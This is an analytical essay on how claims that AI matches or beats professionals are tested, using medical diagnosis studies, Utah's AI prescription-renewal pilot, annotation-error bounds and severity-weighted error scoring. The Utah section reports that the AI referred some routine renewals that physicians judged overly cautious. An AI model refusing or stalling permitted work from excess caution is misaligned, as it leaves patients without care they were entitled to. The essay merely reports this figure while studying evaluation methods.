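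The *Science* paper partly addressed this by adding more typical cases from an emergency department, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. MAI-DxO's 33-point lead was smaller than on the journal's cases. Its score hardly changed, so the lead shrank mostly because physicians did better on cases closer to their usual work.

### Simulated cases and real patients

All of these were written cases. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older multiple-choice tests because "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). Microsoft's test improves on them in this respect, but it also opens with a short summary that a doctor wrote. Neither the AI nor the physicians had to notice that a patient was breathing fast or work out what a frightened patient meant.

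MIRA, a system developed at TU Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions, came closer to hospital work. Published in *Nature* in June 2026, it works inside a simulated hospital information system, where it reviews a patient's records, orders tests and prepares decisions about diagnosis and treatment. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA can choose from more than 85,000 options across eleven tools, and that it outperformed doctors in diagnosing conditions such as pancreatic cancer and pneumonia. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) reports that the cases came from real patients and that MIRA was more accurate than the physician comparison groups. It also made safe treatment decisions that followed medical guidelines.

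The simulation was retrospective, using records of patients who had already been through the hospital. These cases are more realistic than a journal's puzzles, but the records contain only what staff asked, measured and wrote down, so part of the diagnostic work was done before the test began. A retrospective test also can't show whether a patient would have recovered sooner under the AI's plan, because nobody followed that plan.

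How much to conclude from such studies became a public dispute in August 2026. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA, argued that AI working alone will probably outperform both physicians and physicians aided by AI. The essay's four authors include the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla. Their argument has three steps:

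1. Language models already rival or outperform licensed physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skills.
3. Where AI alone consistently beats people alone, it also beats the two together, so a physician who checks the AI's work is likely to make it worse.

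The third step depends heavily on the word "consistently". In the sorting example, the AI makes 100 errors and the staff make 200. Yet if the AI takes the routine messages and the staff take the complex ones, they make only 30 + 40 = 70 errors in total. This split works only if someone can tell the two kinds apart in advance, and they will make some errors in doing so. Even so, an AI that makes fewer errors on average may do best with human help. To rule that out, Emanuel and colleagues would need to show that AI outperforms physicians on every kind of case that a hospital could recognise and hand to a physician.

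The essay contradicted the position of the American Medical Association (AMA), which regularly calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist physicians. The AMA was among the medical authorities that sharply opposed the essay, according to 0dev's *Controversial JAMA Paper Claiming AI Outperforms Doctors Sparks Medical Backlash*. The essay relied on scores of simulated cases, and the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that its argument "remains unproven" because the studies weren't based on real-world medicine, as Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reported.

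Emanuel conceded that few of the studies had taken place in real clinics, and attributed this to a lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment for AI that works alone. Regulators want real-world evidence before they give permission, and developers need permission to collect it. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't make the simulated results stronger. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, also urged caution, drawing on medicine's long experience of trying to improve care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji pointed to Donabedian's triad, which is traditionally used to assess care by its structure, process and patient outcomes. Diagnostic accuracy in a simulation is a measure of process, and better processes don't always lead to healthier patients.

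Researchers can avoid the permission problem by letting physicians keep making the decisions while the AI assesses the same patients separately. Microsoft plans such a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. Lapid reports that the study will test how well the tool sorts patients by urgency in emergency department waiting rooms. This will give better evidence than any written case of how the tool handles contact with patients, though sorting by urgency is a narrower task than diagnosis.

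### One model in one configuration

By the time a study appears, the AI it tested may be out of date. The Decoder noted that newer models had already overtaken the ones underlying MIRA and AMIE when *Nature* published the studies. The 2025 MAI-DxO results show how much performance depends on the exact system, so a newer model can't be assumed to do at least as well. All the figures below come from the same 304 cases.

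| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians in that study spent an average of $2,963 a case. One configuration of MAI-DxO cost less than that and another reached 85.5%, but no single configuration did both. A hospital that bought MAI-DxO expecting both results could be disappointed with either configuration.

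Nori and colleagues stressed that MAI-DxO works with models from many companies and raises their accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, so a hospital needn't switch to each new release. This is good evidence that the method helps, but a developer can't claim the 85.5% score for a different model, because a weak model would still score well below o3 after gaining 11 points. A parity claim should therefore identify the exact model, its instructions, the tools it can use, any limits on time or spending, and how the system combines several attempts. If another company supplies the model, the developer also needs a guarantee that the supplier won't replace it under the same name.

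An update can reduce an AI's total errors while making it worse at some tasks. Suppose a new version of the sorting AI missorts 10 routine messages and 80 complex ones a day. Its total falls from 100 errors to 90, but its shortfall against the staff on complex messages grows from 3 points to 4. The staff now make fewer errors overall than the AI once complex messages exceed 29% of the mix, compared with 32.5% before.

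The old test may also be unsuitable for a newer model. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases apart partly because most of them had appeared after the models finished training, so the models couldn't have memorised those answers. A model trained a year later may have seen all 56. Testing it would require new cases, and people would have to attempt those too to provide a human baseline.

### Approving updates in advance

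A regulator could demand a new application for every update, but that would discourage developers from fixing faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can instead approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and once the FDA has authorised the plan it can make those changes without applying again. Congress wrote the arrangement into law in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

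- A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

If an update fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer should record the failure and not implement the update. A change that the plan doesn't cover may need a new application. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

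For the sorting AI, a plan might allow retraining every three months on recent messages from the same health service. Each new version would have to pass a test on unseen messages, with separate error limits for routine and complex messages. The update described above would fail if the limit for complex messages were 7%. Extending the AI to another language would fall outside the plan. Switching to a different underlying model probably would too, because the developer could hardly describe in advance how its errors would differ.

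The FDA assesses whether a device is safe and effective, not whether it matches human performance. A certifier of parity claims could borrow the procedure but would have to include the human baseline among the pass marks. It would also have to decide which earlier version to compare each update with. If each version is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could make the AI five points worse without any of them failing. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version that has none of the changes. The 2022 law has a similar rule for manufacturers who seek clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan.

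## Deciding what counts as an error

So far, we have counted every missorted message in the health service as one error and assumed that somebody always knows which pile it belongs in. Both simplifications can mislead, because a total doesn't show which kinds of mistake the AI makes, and the people who supply the right answers are sometimes wrong.

### Errors that one accuracy figure merges

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 daily messages are urgent. A sorter can miss an urgent message by marking it routine, or raise a false alarm by marking a routine message urgent. The staff's 200 errors and the AI's 100 might divide like this:

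| | Urgent messages missed (of 500) | False alarms (of 9,500) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 (4%) | 180 (1.9%) | 98% |
| AI | 60 (12%) | 40 (0.4%) | 99% |

The AI is more accurate but misses three times as many urgent messages. Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 5% of messages are urgent, so a sorter that marked everything routine would be 95% accurate and miss every urgent one. Developers can also change how readily the AI marks a message urgent, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A parity claim therefore needs the rates of both missed urgent messages and routine messages marked urgent, measured at the setting the service will use.

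A system can also err by leaving something out. A prescriber can make a mistake by renewing a drug that the patient should have stopped taking, but also by failing to ask about a new drug that interacts with it. Omissions are easy to undercount, because a checker who reads only what the AI wrote has to notice what isn't there. Omissions were also the main weakness of the cheap first-draft transcripts of the Switchboard calls.

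### Guessing and admitting ignorance

When a system can answer "I don't know", plain accuracy scores that response the same as a confident wrong answer. This rewards guessing, since some guesses turn out right. But the person asking may act on a confident wrong answer, whereas they will look elsewhere if the system says it doesn't know.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, measures this on a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini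 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong, because the calculation leaves out everything the model got right. Take two invented models and 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Model B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 20% |

Model B has a third of Model A's hallucination rate but gives twice as many wrong answers, because it lacks the knowledge to answer far more of the questions. A parity claim should therefore report the number of correct, wrong and declined answers. The human comparison group also needs to be allowed to decline, since forcing people to answer turns gaps in their knowledge into wrong answers.

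Other researchers define "hallucination" differently. Doctronic's 99.2% figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), which counted a hallucination only when the AI's notes contained a diagnosis or treatment that the patient's conversation didn't support. A note that left out an important symptom would therefore have passed. The study found no hallucinations in 500 consultations, though by its calculation the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%.

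### When the reference answer is wrong

For most tasks, the reference answers come from people. Suppose a senior nurse supplies them for the sorting test and wrongly marks 50 urgent messages as routine. An AI that correctly marks those 50 as urgent loses 50 points, while an AI that has learned to make the same mistakes as the nurse loses none. The problem gets worse as AI improves. If an AI makes 50 real errors and avoids all of the nurse's, the test records 100 errors, and half of them are actually the nurse's.

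Published benchmarks contain such mistakes. In one SuperGLUE question that Declerck and colleagues reproduced, a passage describes shower gel as a "perfectly acceptable substitute" for shampoo. The question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A careful reader would answer no and be marked wrong, but a machine may give the official answer because it has picked up accidental patterns in the training data that predict that answer even without real evidence for it.

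Using people as the reference can also lower the human score. For SQuAD1.1, an early reading test, at least three people answered each question, and one person's answer was scored against the others as the "human prediction". Someone who understood the passage as well as the others could lose points by marking a slightly different phrase. The best system beat the resulting human score by 8.3 points, but Declerck and colleagues thought the method probably understated how well people had done.

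### Comparing accuracy when nobody knows the right answers

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, asked what can be proved when no reliable answers exist. Their method applies to tasks with a fixed set of possible labels. It needs only two measurements: how often human annotators agree with one another, and how often the model agrees with their combined answer. These give an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's.

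The ceiling works as follows. Suppose two nurses are each right about 90% of messages. Xu and colleagues assume that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual, which is plausible because easy cases are easy for everyone. Both nurses are then right at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and whenever both are right they agree. So they must agree on at least 81% of messages. Turned around, this means that two equally good nurses who agree on only 81% of messages can't be right more than 90% of the time. For K annotators, the general result is:

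average human accuracy ≤ U = √(average agreement over all K × K pairs)

Each annotator is also paired with themselves, and agreement in these self-pairs is always 100%. Including them makes the average product of two accuracies exactly equal to the square of the average accuracy, so the result holds even when annotators differ in accuracy.

For the floor, Xu and colleagues combine the annotators' labels, for example by majority vote, and measure how often the model agrees with the result. This score is too high if the model sometimes repeats the majority's mistakes, and too low if it is sometimes right when the majority is wrong. The second assumption is that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as to repeat the majority's wrong one. In that case the score can't overstate the model's accuracy:

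model accuracy ≥ L = agreement with the majority

If L is greater than U, the model is more accurate than the average annotator, even though nobody has seen a single true answer.

Xu and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a test of 10,000 sentence pairs. Five annotators labelled each pair according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Their figures imply that two different annotators chose the same label about 77.3% of the time. Average agreement rises to 81.8% when each annotator is also compared with themselves, which accounts for five of the 25 comparisons. The square root of this average puts a ceiling of 90.4% on the average annotator's accuracy. SemBERT, a language model from 2020, matched the majority label 91.9% of the time, so its accuracy was at least 1.5 points above the average annotator's if both assumptions hold.

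The paper gives a confidence of 99.97% that SemBERT was better. That figure accounts for chance in which sentences were in the test, but not for the possibility that an assumption is false. It also uses a human ceiling of 0.879, which leaves out the self-pairs and isn't guaranteed to hold when a small group of annotators differ in accuracy. With the proved ceiling of 0.904, the same formula gives a confidence of about 70% at best.

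The method can also be inconclusive. On a test of rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, the human ceiling was 0.790 and the best model's floor was 0.591. The model might still have been more accurate than people, because its true accuracy could be well above the floor and theirs well below the ceiling.

### Mistakes that people share

Shared human mistakes make annotators agree more often, which raises the human ceiling. The ceiling is still valid, but it is harder for a model to beat. The floor under the model, however, can become invalid. A majority vote removes slips that only one or two people make but keeps a mistake that most people make, and a model trained on people's answers can learn that mistake.

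The method gives the wrong verdict in this invented case. A large group answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 of which are misleading. Each person is right on 90% of the ordinary questions but only 40% of the misleading ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. The majority is therefore right on every ordinary question and wrong on every misleading one. The AI has learned to give the majority's answer to all the misleading questions.

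| Number of questions on which | Ordinary (900) | Misleading (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average person is right | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| two people agree, on average | 738 | 52 | 790 |
| the AI matches the majority | 837 | 100 | 937 |
| the AI is right | 837 | 0 | 837 |

The upper bound on human accuracy is √0.79, or 88.9%, and the apparent lower bound on the AI's accuracy is 93.7%, so the method certifies the AI as better than people. In fact the AI is right 83.7% of the time and the average person 85%. The assumption about people holds in this example, but the assumption about the AI fails because the AI always repeats the majority's mistake on misleading questions.

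Both assumptions held when Xu and colleagues tested them on computer-generated pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, for which the most common colour or shape was known. But those models learned from generated pictures, so they had no human mistakes to copy, whereas the models tested on SNLI had learned from human labels. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers wherever possible to check the assumptions. A certifier should insist on this and make sure the set includes questions people commonly get wrong.

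### Where better reference answers come from

Sometimes waiting for the outcome is enough to identify an error. A biopsy shows whether the tumour was there, and a patient whose message was marked as routine may turn up in an emergency department the next day. These outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the AI, but they take time to arrive and can mislead, since patients often recover despite a bad decision. They are also available only for the decision that somebody carried out. If a doctor renews a prescription that the AI would have refused, nobody finds out what would have happened to the patient without it.

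Utah's prescription pilot shows how little early outcome data can establish. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to report any adverse health outcome from a renewal that it becomes aware of. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office, which had left most outcome measures for later phases. The lack of reports is reassuring but weak evidence when the numbers are small. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no such harm in 250 renewals.

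An expert panel is quicker. Several specialists judge each case independently and then discuss the ones they disagree on, ideally with information that wasn't available at the time, such as later test results. This removes individual slips but not mistaken beliefs that the whole profession shares. Panelists should answer before they see the AI's answers, and they shouldn't be the people whose performance the test measures. They should also review some of the cases on which the AI and the comparison group agreed, because a panel that looks only at disagreements will miss mistakes that both made.

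### What agreement with physicians measured in Utah

The study behind Doctronic's 99.2% met none of these conditions. The AI interviewed each patient first, and the clinician received its notes before the video consultation. The study then used the clinicians' decisions as the reference, so if a clinician trusted a mistaken note, the AI's error would have counted as an agreement.

The definition of a match was also generous. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compared the two treatment plans and judged them compatible in 496 of 500 consultations, meaning they should lead to similar results for the patient. An AI judge also scored how similarly a clinician would interpret the case from each set of notes, and the average was only 6.1 out of 10. Evidently, many pairs of notes differed considerably but still counted as a match on treatment.

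One physician then reviewed the 97 cases in which GPT-4 had found different leading diagnoses. The reviewer preferred the AI's reasoning in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine, couldn't decide in 17, and found that in the other 36 the two had made the same diagnosis in different words. These results favour the AI, but the reviewer knew which notes were whose. Hayat and colleagues had found it impractical to hide this, because the AI's notes were so uniform that anyone would recognise them after a few pairs. The physician also didn't review the roughly 400 cases with matching diagnoses, so the review couldn't catch any mistakes the AI and the clinician shared in those cases.

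News coverage soon made these details easy to miss. A January 2026 article by Deseret News (2026) about prescription renewals opened with key points that included the company's claim that its system "matches up with physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time". The article mentioned only further down that the figure came from urgent-care cases.

The pilot has since produced data on real renewals. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Combining these shares with the physicians' verdicts gives the following result for every 100 requests:

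| The AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | about 65.5 | about 6.5, wanting more information, such as lab results |
| Refer to a physician (28) | about 19.3 | about 8.7, finding the referral overly cautious |

Overall agreement is thus about 85%, but more than half of the disagreements were about excessive caution, which the state called "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* goes further and requires companies to treat a referral as the tool working correctly. The disagreements over the 6.5 renewals matter more for safety, and in those the physicians complained of missing information. If they were right, these were omissions, but the figures don't show how many of the renewals would have harmed anyone.

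State officials also told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. This comparison is better than raw agreement, because two physicians won't agree on every renewal either. The published second reviews can't support the officials' claim on their own, because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had held back. The second physician approved about two thirds of those, so physicians clearly differ on difficult cases, but this doesn't show how often they would agree across all renewals. Measuring that would require several physicians to judge the same random sample of requests without seeing the AI's recommendation or each other's answers. The state could then also calculate Xu and colleagues' ceiling on the physicians' accuracy.

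Fierce Healthcare reported that in August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every renewal. The state originally required Doctronic to complete 250 prescriptions in total before moving on. It now requires 250 in each group of medicines, as well as the office's approval, before that group can advance. The office has also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list. The agreement's 12-month term ran to October 2026, and late that month the office said it still had to decide whether to continue.

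Utah is extending the approach to harder tasks. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported on October 6 that three new pilots could eventually let AI provide care plans and medications without human review. Under another agreement, Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams and gels. The choice of reference answer matters even more for a new diagnosis than for a renewal, which starts from a prescription a physician has already written.

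### Work with no single right answer

A translation, a logo or a market report can be good in many different ways, so an answer key is little use. Evaluators can instead show judges two pieces of work, without revealing which one the AI produced, and ask which is better. Läubli and colleagues compared Microsoft's news translations with human ones in this way. This method can show that the AI did better than the person, which a test of agreement can't. But judges can reward only what they notice, so a well-written report with an invented figure may win if nobody checks the figure. Judges who recognise the AI's style, as Doctronic's reviewer could, are also no longer blind.

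The Remote Labor Index also uses a professional's work as the standard rather than as an answer key. Mazeika and colleagues, who introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), give AI agents freelance projects that clients have paid for and count how often judges consider the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

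An AI could match professionals without scoring 100%, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is two fifths of the way to parity. If a second, equally skilled professional did every project and judges never called a tie, they would rate the second person's work at least as good as the first's about half the time. If they called a tie on 20% of projects, the figure would be 60%. The score that amounts to parity therefore depends on how often judges call a tie, and it can be found by having a second group of professionals do the same projects. The 58.7% of projects on which Fable 5.2 fell short also count a slightly weaker design the same as a file that the client can't open.

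## Weighting errors by the harm they do

An assessor has to measure how much harm each error does to distinguish a slightly weaker design from a file that won't open. Sometimes harm has a natural unit, such as lost value. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI buyers choose between two sellers' contracts, and measures both accuracy and how much value the buyer gave up compared with the best option, which is sometimes to buy nothing.

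A missorted message has no price, so the health service needs to group errors that do roughly similar harm into severity classes and give each class a severity weight. An error is minor if it wastes time but leaves the patient no worse off, moderate if it causes avoidable pain or extra treatment, and severe if it risks death or lasting injury. A false alarm can be moderate if it sends someone to hospital unnecessarily, and a missed urgent message can be minor if the patient phones an hour later anyway.

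The definitions also have to say whether graders should judge an error by the harm it caused or by the harm that was likely at the time. If someone marks a report of chest pain as routine and the cause turns out to be indigestion, only luck prevented harm. Grading by likely harm removes this luck, so it gives steadier results from the same number of cases. Either way, graders shouldn't know whether a person or the AI made the error.

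### Half the errors and 40% more harm

Suppose graders divide the day's errors as follows, and the service gives the three classes weights of 1, 10 and 100:

| | Minor (weight 1) | Moderate (weight 10) | Severe (weight 100) | Errors | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 150 | 45 | 5 | 200 | 1,100 |
| AI | 60 | 28 | 12 | 100 | 1,540 |

The AI makes half as many errors as the staff but does 40% more harm. Its 12 severe errors alone add 1,200 points, more than all 200 of the staff's errors combined. Over 10,000 messages, the expected loss per message is 0.11 points for the staff and 0.154 for the AI.

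This verdict depends on the weight of 100. Call the severe weight s and keep the other two weights as they are:

Staff: 150 × 1 + 45 × 10 + 5s = 600 + 5s

AI: 60 × 1 + 28 × 10 + 12s = 340 + 12s

With the AI, the service makes 90 fewer minor errors and 17 fewer moderate ones a day, but seven more severe ones. The errors avoided do as much harm as 260 minor errors, so the totals are equal when 260 = 7s, which gives a break-even weight of about 37. If a severe error does more than 37 times the harm of a minor one, the service's errors do more total harm with the AI than without it.

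The break-even weight is sensitive to the grading. If graders moved two of the AI's severe errors down to moderate, the weight would rise from 37 to 48. Severe errors are also rare, so counting them reliably requires a much larger test.

### When the exact weights don't matter

If the AI had made 60 minor, 28 moderate and 4 severe errors, it would have made no more errors of any severity than the staff, so its weighted total couldn't be higher than theirs whatever weights the service chose.

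A looser condition is enough if everyone agrees on the order of the classes. Count the severe errors, then the moderate and severe errors together, then all errors. If the AI is no worse on any of these three counts, its weighted total can't be higher, because the total can be rewritten as:

minor weight × all errors

\+ (moderate weight − minor weight) × (moderate + severe errors)

\+ (severe weight − moderate weight) × severe errors

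If a worse error never weighs less than a milder one, none of the three multipliers is negative. An AI with 60 minor, 46 moderate and 4 severe errors would therefore pass. It makes one more moderate error than the staff but one fewer severe error, so its moderate and severe errors add up to 50, the same as theirs.

The AI in the table passes on all errors (100 against 200) and on moderate and severe errors together (40 against 50), but fails on severe errors (12 against 5). Its developer can claim parity only for a range of weights. With a minor weight of 1 and a moderate weight of m, the claim holds when the severe weight is at most (90 + 17m)/7:

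| Moderate weight | Highest severe weight at which the AI matches the staff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 37 |
| 20 | 61 |

A certificate could include this table and the number of errors in each class. A hospital that thinks a severe error is as bad as 50 minor ones, and a moderate error as bad as 10 minor ones, could then see that the claim doesn't hold for its purposes. Some people could agree on the verdict without agreeing on the weights, because anyone who thinks a severe error is worse than 16 moderate ones should reject this AI, even if they aren't sure how moderate errors compare with minor ones.

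### Severity weights in translation

Translators have used severity weights for years. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for grading translations that came out of an EU-funded project. An evaluator marks every error in a sample with a type, such as omission or mistranslation, and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score, using weights that users choose to suit what the customer has asked for. Trained linguists often disagree about the severity of an error in a single sentence, but their overall scores tend to agree on larger samples. A community group at the web standards body W3C is now updating MQM for generative AI.

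The European Parliament, which buys translations from outside contractors, publishes its multipliers for minor, major and critical errors in the Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024). They are 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. In a 1,500-character sample, for an error type with a weight of 1, a translation loses about 3 of its 100 points for a minor error, 10 for a major error and all 100 for a critical error.

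Researchers disagree on whether to have a separate class for critical errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues gave minor errors a weight of 1 and major errors a weight of 5. They dropped the critical class because they expected the distinction between critical and major errors to be highly subjective, though they gave a passage too garbled to analyse a weight of 25. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of how well AI translates memes, also merged the two classes. That seems reasonable for memes, but a mistranslated dose on a medicine label shows why others keep the classes separate. *LQM* (2026) gives a critical error a weight of 25, while *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) cites 10 as MQM's suggested weight.

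Freitag and colleagues had professional translators grade ten English translations of the same Chinese news, two of them by people. The better human translation averaged 3.43 penalty points per segment and the best machine translation 5.03. Minor errors hardly contributed to this gap. The other human translation received more penalty points for minor errors than any of the other nine, but it still came second because it had far fewer major errors than the machine translations.

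Removing the weights gives a rough count of errors, if we ignore the special weights for punctuation and garbled passages. The best machine made about 28% more errors than the better human translator, but its penalty score was 47% higher. The human translators did better on both measures, but the simple count makes the machine look closer to parity than it was.

### Harmful medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures the potential harm of medical advice from 31 language models, using 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians independently rated every action on a list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A model made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a needed one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated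 it so, which probably lowers the number of severe errors.

In this first version of the study, from December 2025, mild, moderate and severe errors had weights of 1, 5 and 25. The safety score for each case is:

safety = 1 − (sum of the error weights, up to a maximum of 25) / 25

One moderate and three mild errors add up to 8, so the case scores 0.68. A single severe error or five moderate ones reduce the score to zero. The score cannot go below zero, so a second severe error in the same case does not lower it further.

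In these results, omissions made up about half of all harmful errors but 77% of the severe ones. A developer trying to reduce the number of harmful errors could work equally on omissions and bad recommendations, but one trying to reduce severe harm should concentrate on omissions.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who only offers reassurance. This adviser made 29 severe errors, fewer than the two worst models, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini, which made about 40 each. But those errors affected about 29% of cases, whereas no model made a severe error in more than 22.2%. The share of patients affected is probably the better measure if one severe error is enough to ruin a patient's treatment.

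Scores on ordinary tests were a poor guide to safety. Only two tests correlated significantly with it, a set of hard science questions and a public vote on chatbot answers, and each explained about 40% of the variation in safety between models. Scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, did not correlate significantly with safety.

The human baseline came from ten internal medicine physicians, who answered 30 of the cases with access to search engines and medical references but not AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on safety, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. The 9.7-point gap is between average physicians and the best of 31 models, so it doesn't show that a typical model is safer than a physician. The scores are also weighted, so different weights could make the gap larger or smaller.

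Grading harm by hand takes a lot of work. Wu and colleagues needed 12,747 ratings, so developers may want an AI to do the grading. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) tries this with a panel of models. It quotes a later NOHARM result, in which up to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. It also cites an experiment in which each AI judge was consistent with itself, but the judges' agreement with each other on absolute scores was only 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

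An AI judge also needs instructions that fit the job. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses an AI judge to score the errors of AI agents from 0 to 10. The judge's instructions class a wrong output as low severity and hitting a supplier's limit on requests as medium. That ranking may suit an engineer who wants to know how badly a run broke down, but it suits a health service less well, because the wrong output is what reaches the patient.

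Physicians may also disagree about harm. In *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs* (2023), 12 physicians judged whether AI answers to 66 questions could harm a patient, and their agreement was 0.09 on a similar scale. That figure overstates their disagreement. No answer struck a majority as harmful, and when nearly all verdicts are the same, this kind of statistic can be close to zero even if raters mostly agree. Wu and colleagues reported 95.5% agreement, but they counted three ratings as agreeing if they fell within three neighbouring points on a nine-point scale. Their physicians also had written definitions of each level of harm and judged one action at a time, which is easier than judging a whole answer.

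### Failures in professional work

OpenAI's GDPval shows what a comparison loses when only the AI's failures have grades. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts to compare AI work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks that they graded in this way, Claude Opus 4.1's work was at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. The researchers then took the GPT-5 work that had lost and asked other experts how bad it was:

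| Verdict on GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: harmful or dangerously wrong | about 3% |
| Bad: not fit for use | about 26% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the professional's | about 48% |
| Better than the professional's after all | about 23% |

Almost half of the GPT-5 failures graded in GDPval were usable work, but nobody graded the professionals' losing work. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-5's worst work did more harm than the professionals' worst work, so GDPval can't rank AI and people by harm.

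The missing grades also affect the estimated savings. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert who tries GPT-5 once, checks the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough would save about $55 on an average task costing $361, but they note that this leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. GPT-5 failed to win 61% of comparisons. If 3% of those failures were catastrophic and the expert missed one in ten of them, about one task in 550 would contain an undetected catastrophic mistake. The saving would disappear if each of these mistakes cost more than about $30,000, assuming professionals working alone don't make similar ones.

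Artificial Analysis has since adapted GDPval to compare models with one another. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on an Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. That gap means Astra should win about 44% of direct comparisons, but it doesn't show how bad Astra's losses would be in the other 56%.

### Choosing the weights

The weights used in these studies give every possible verdict on the health service's AI. Nobody designed the translation weights for patient messages, so the table shows only how much depends on the choice:

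| Source of the weights | Minor, moderate, severe | Staff total | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues, without a critical class | 1, 5, 5 | 400 | 260 |
| MQM's suggested weights | 1, 5, 10 | 425 | 320 |
| Wu and colleagues; *LQM* | 1, 5, 25 | 500 | 500 |
| European Parliament | 1, 3, 30 | 435 | 504 |

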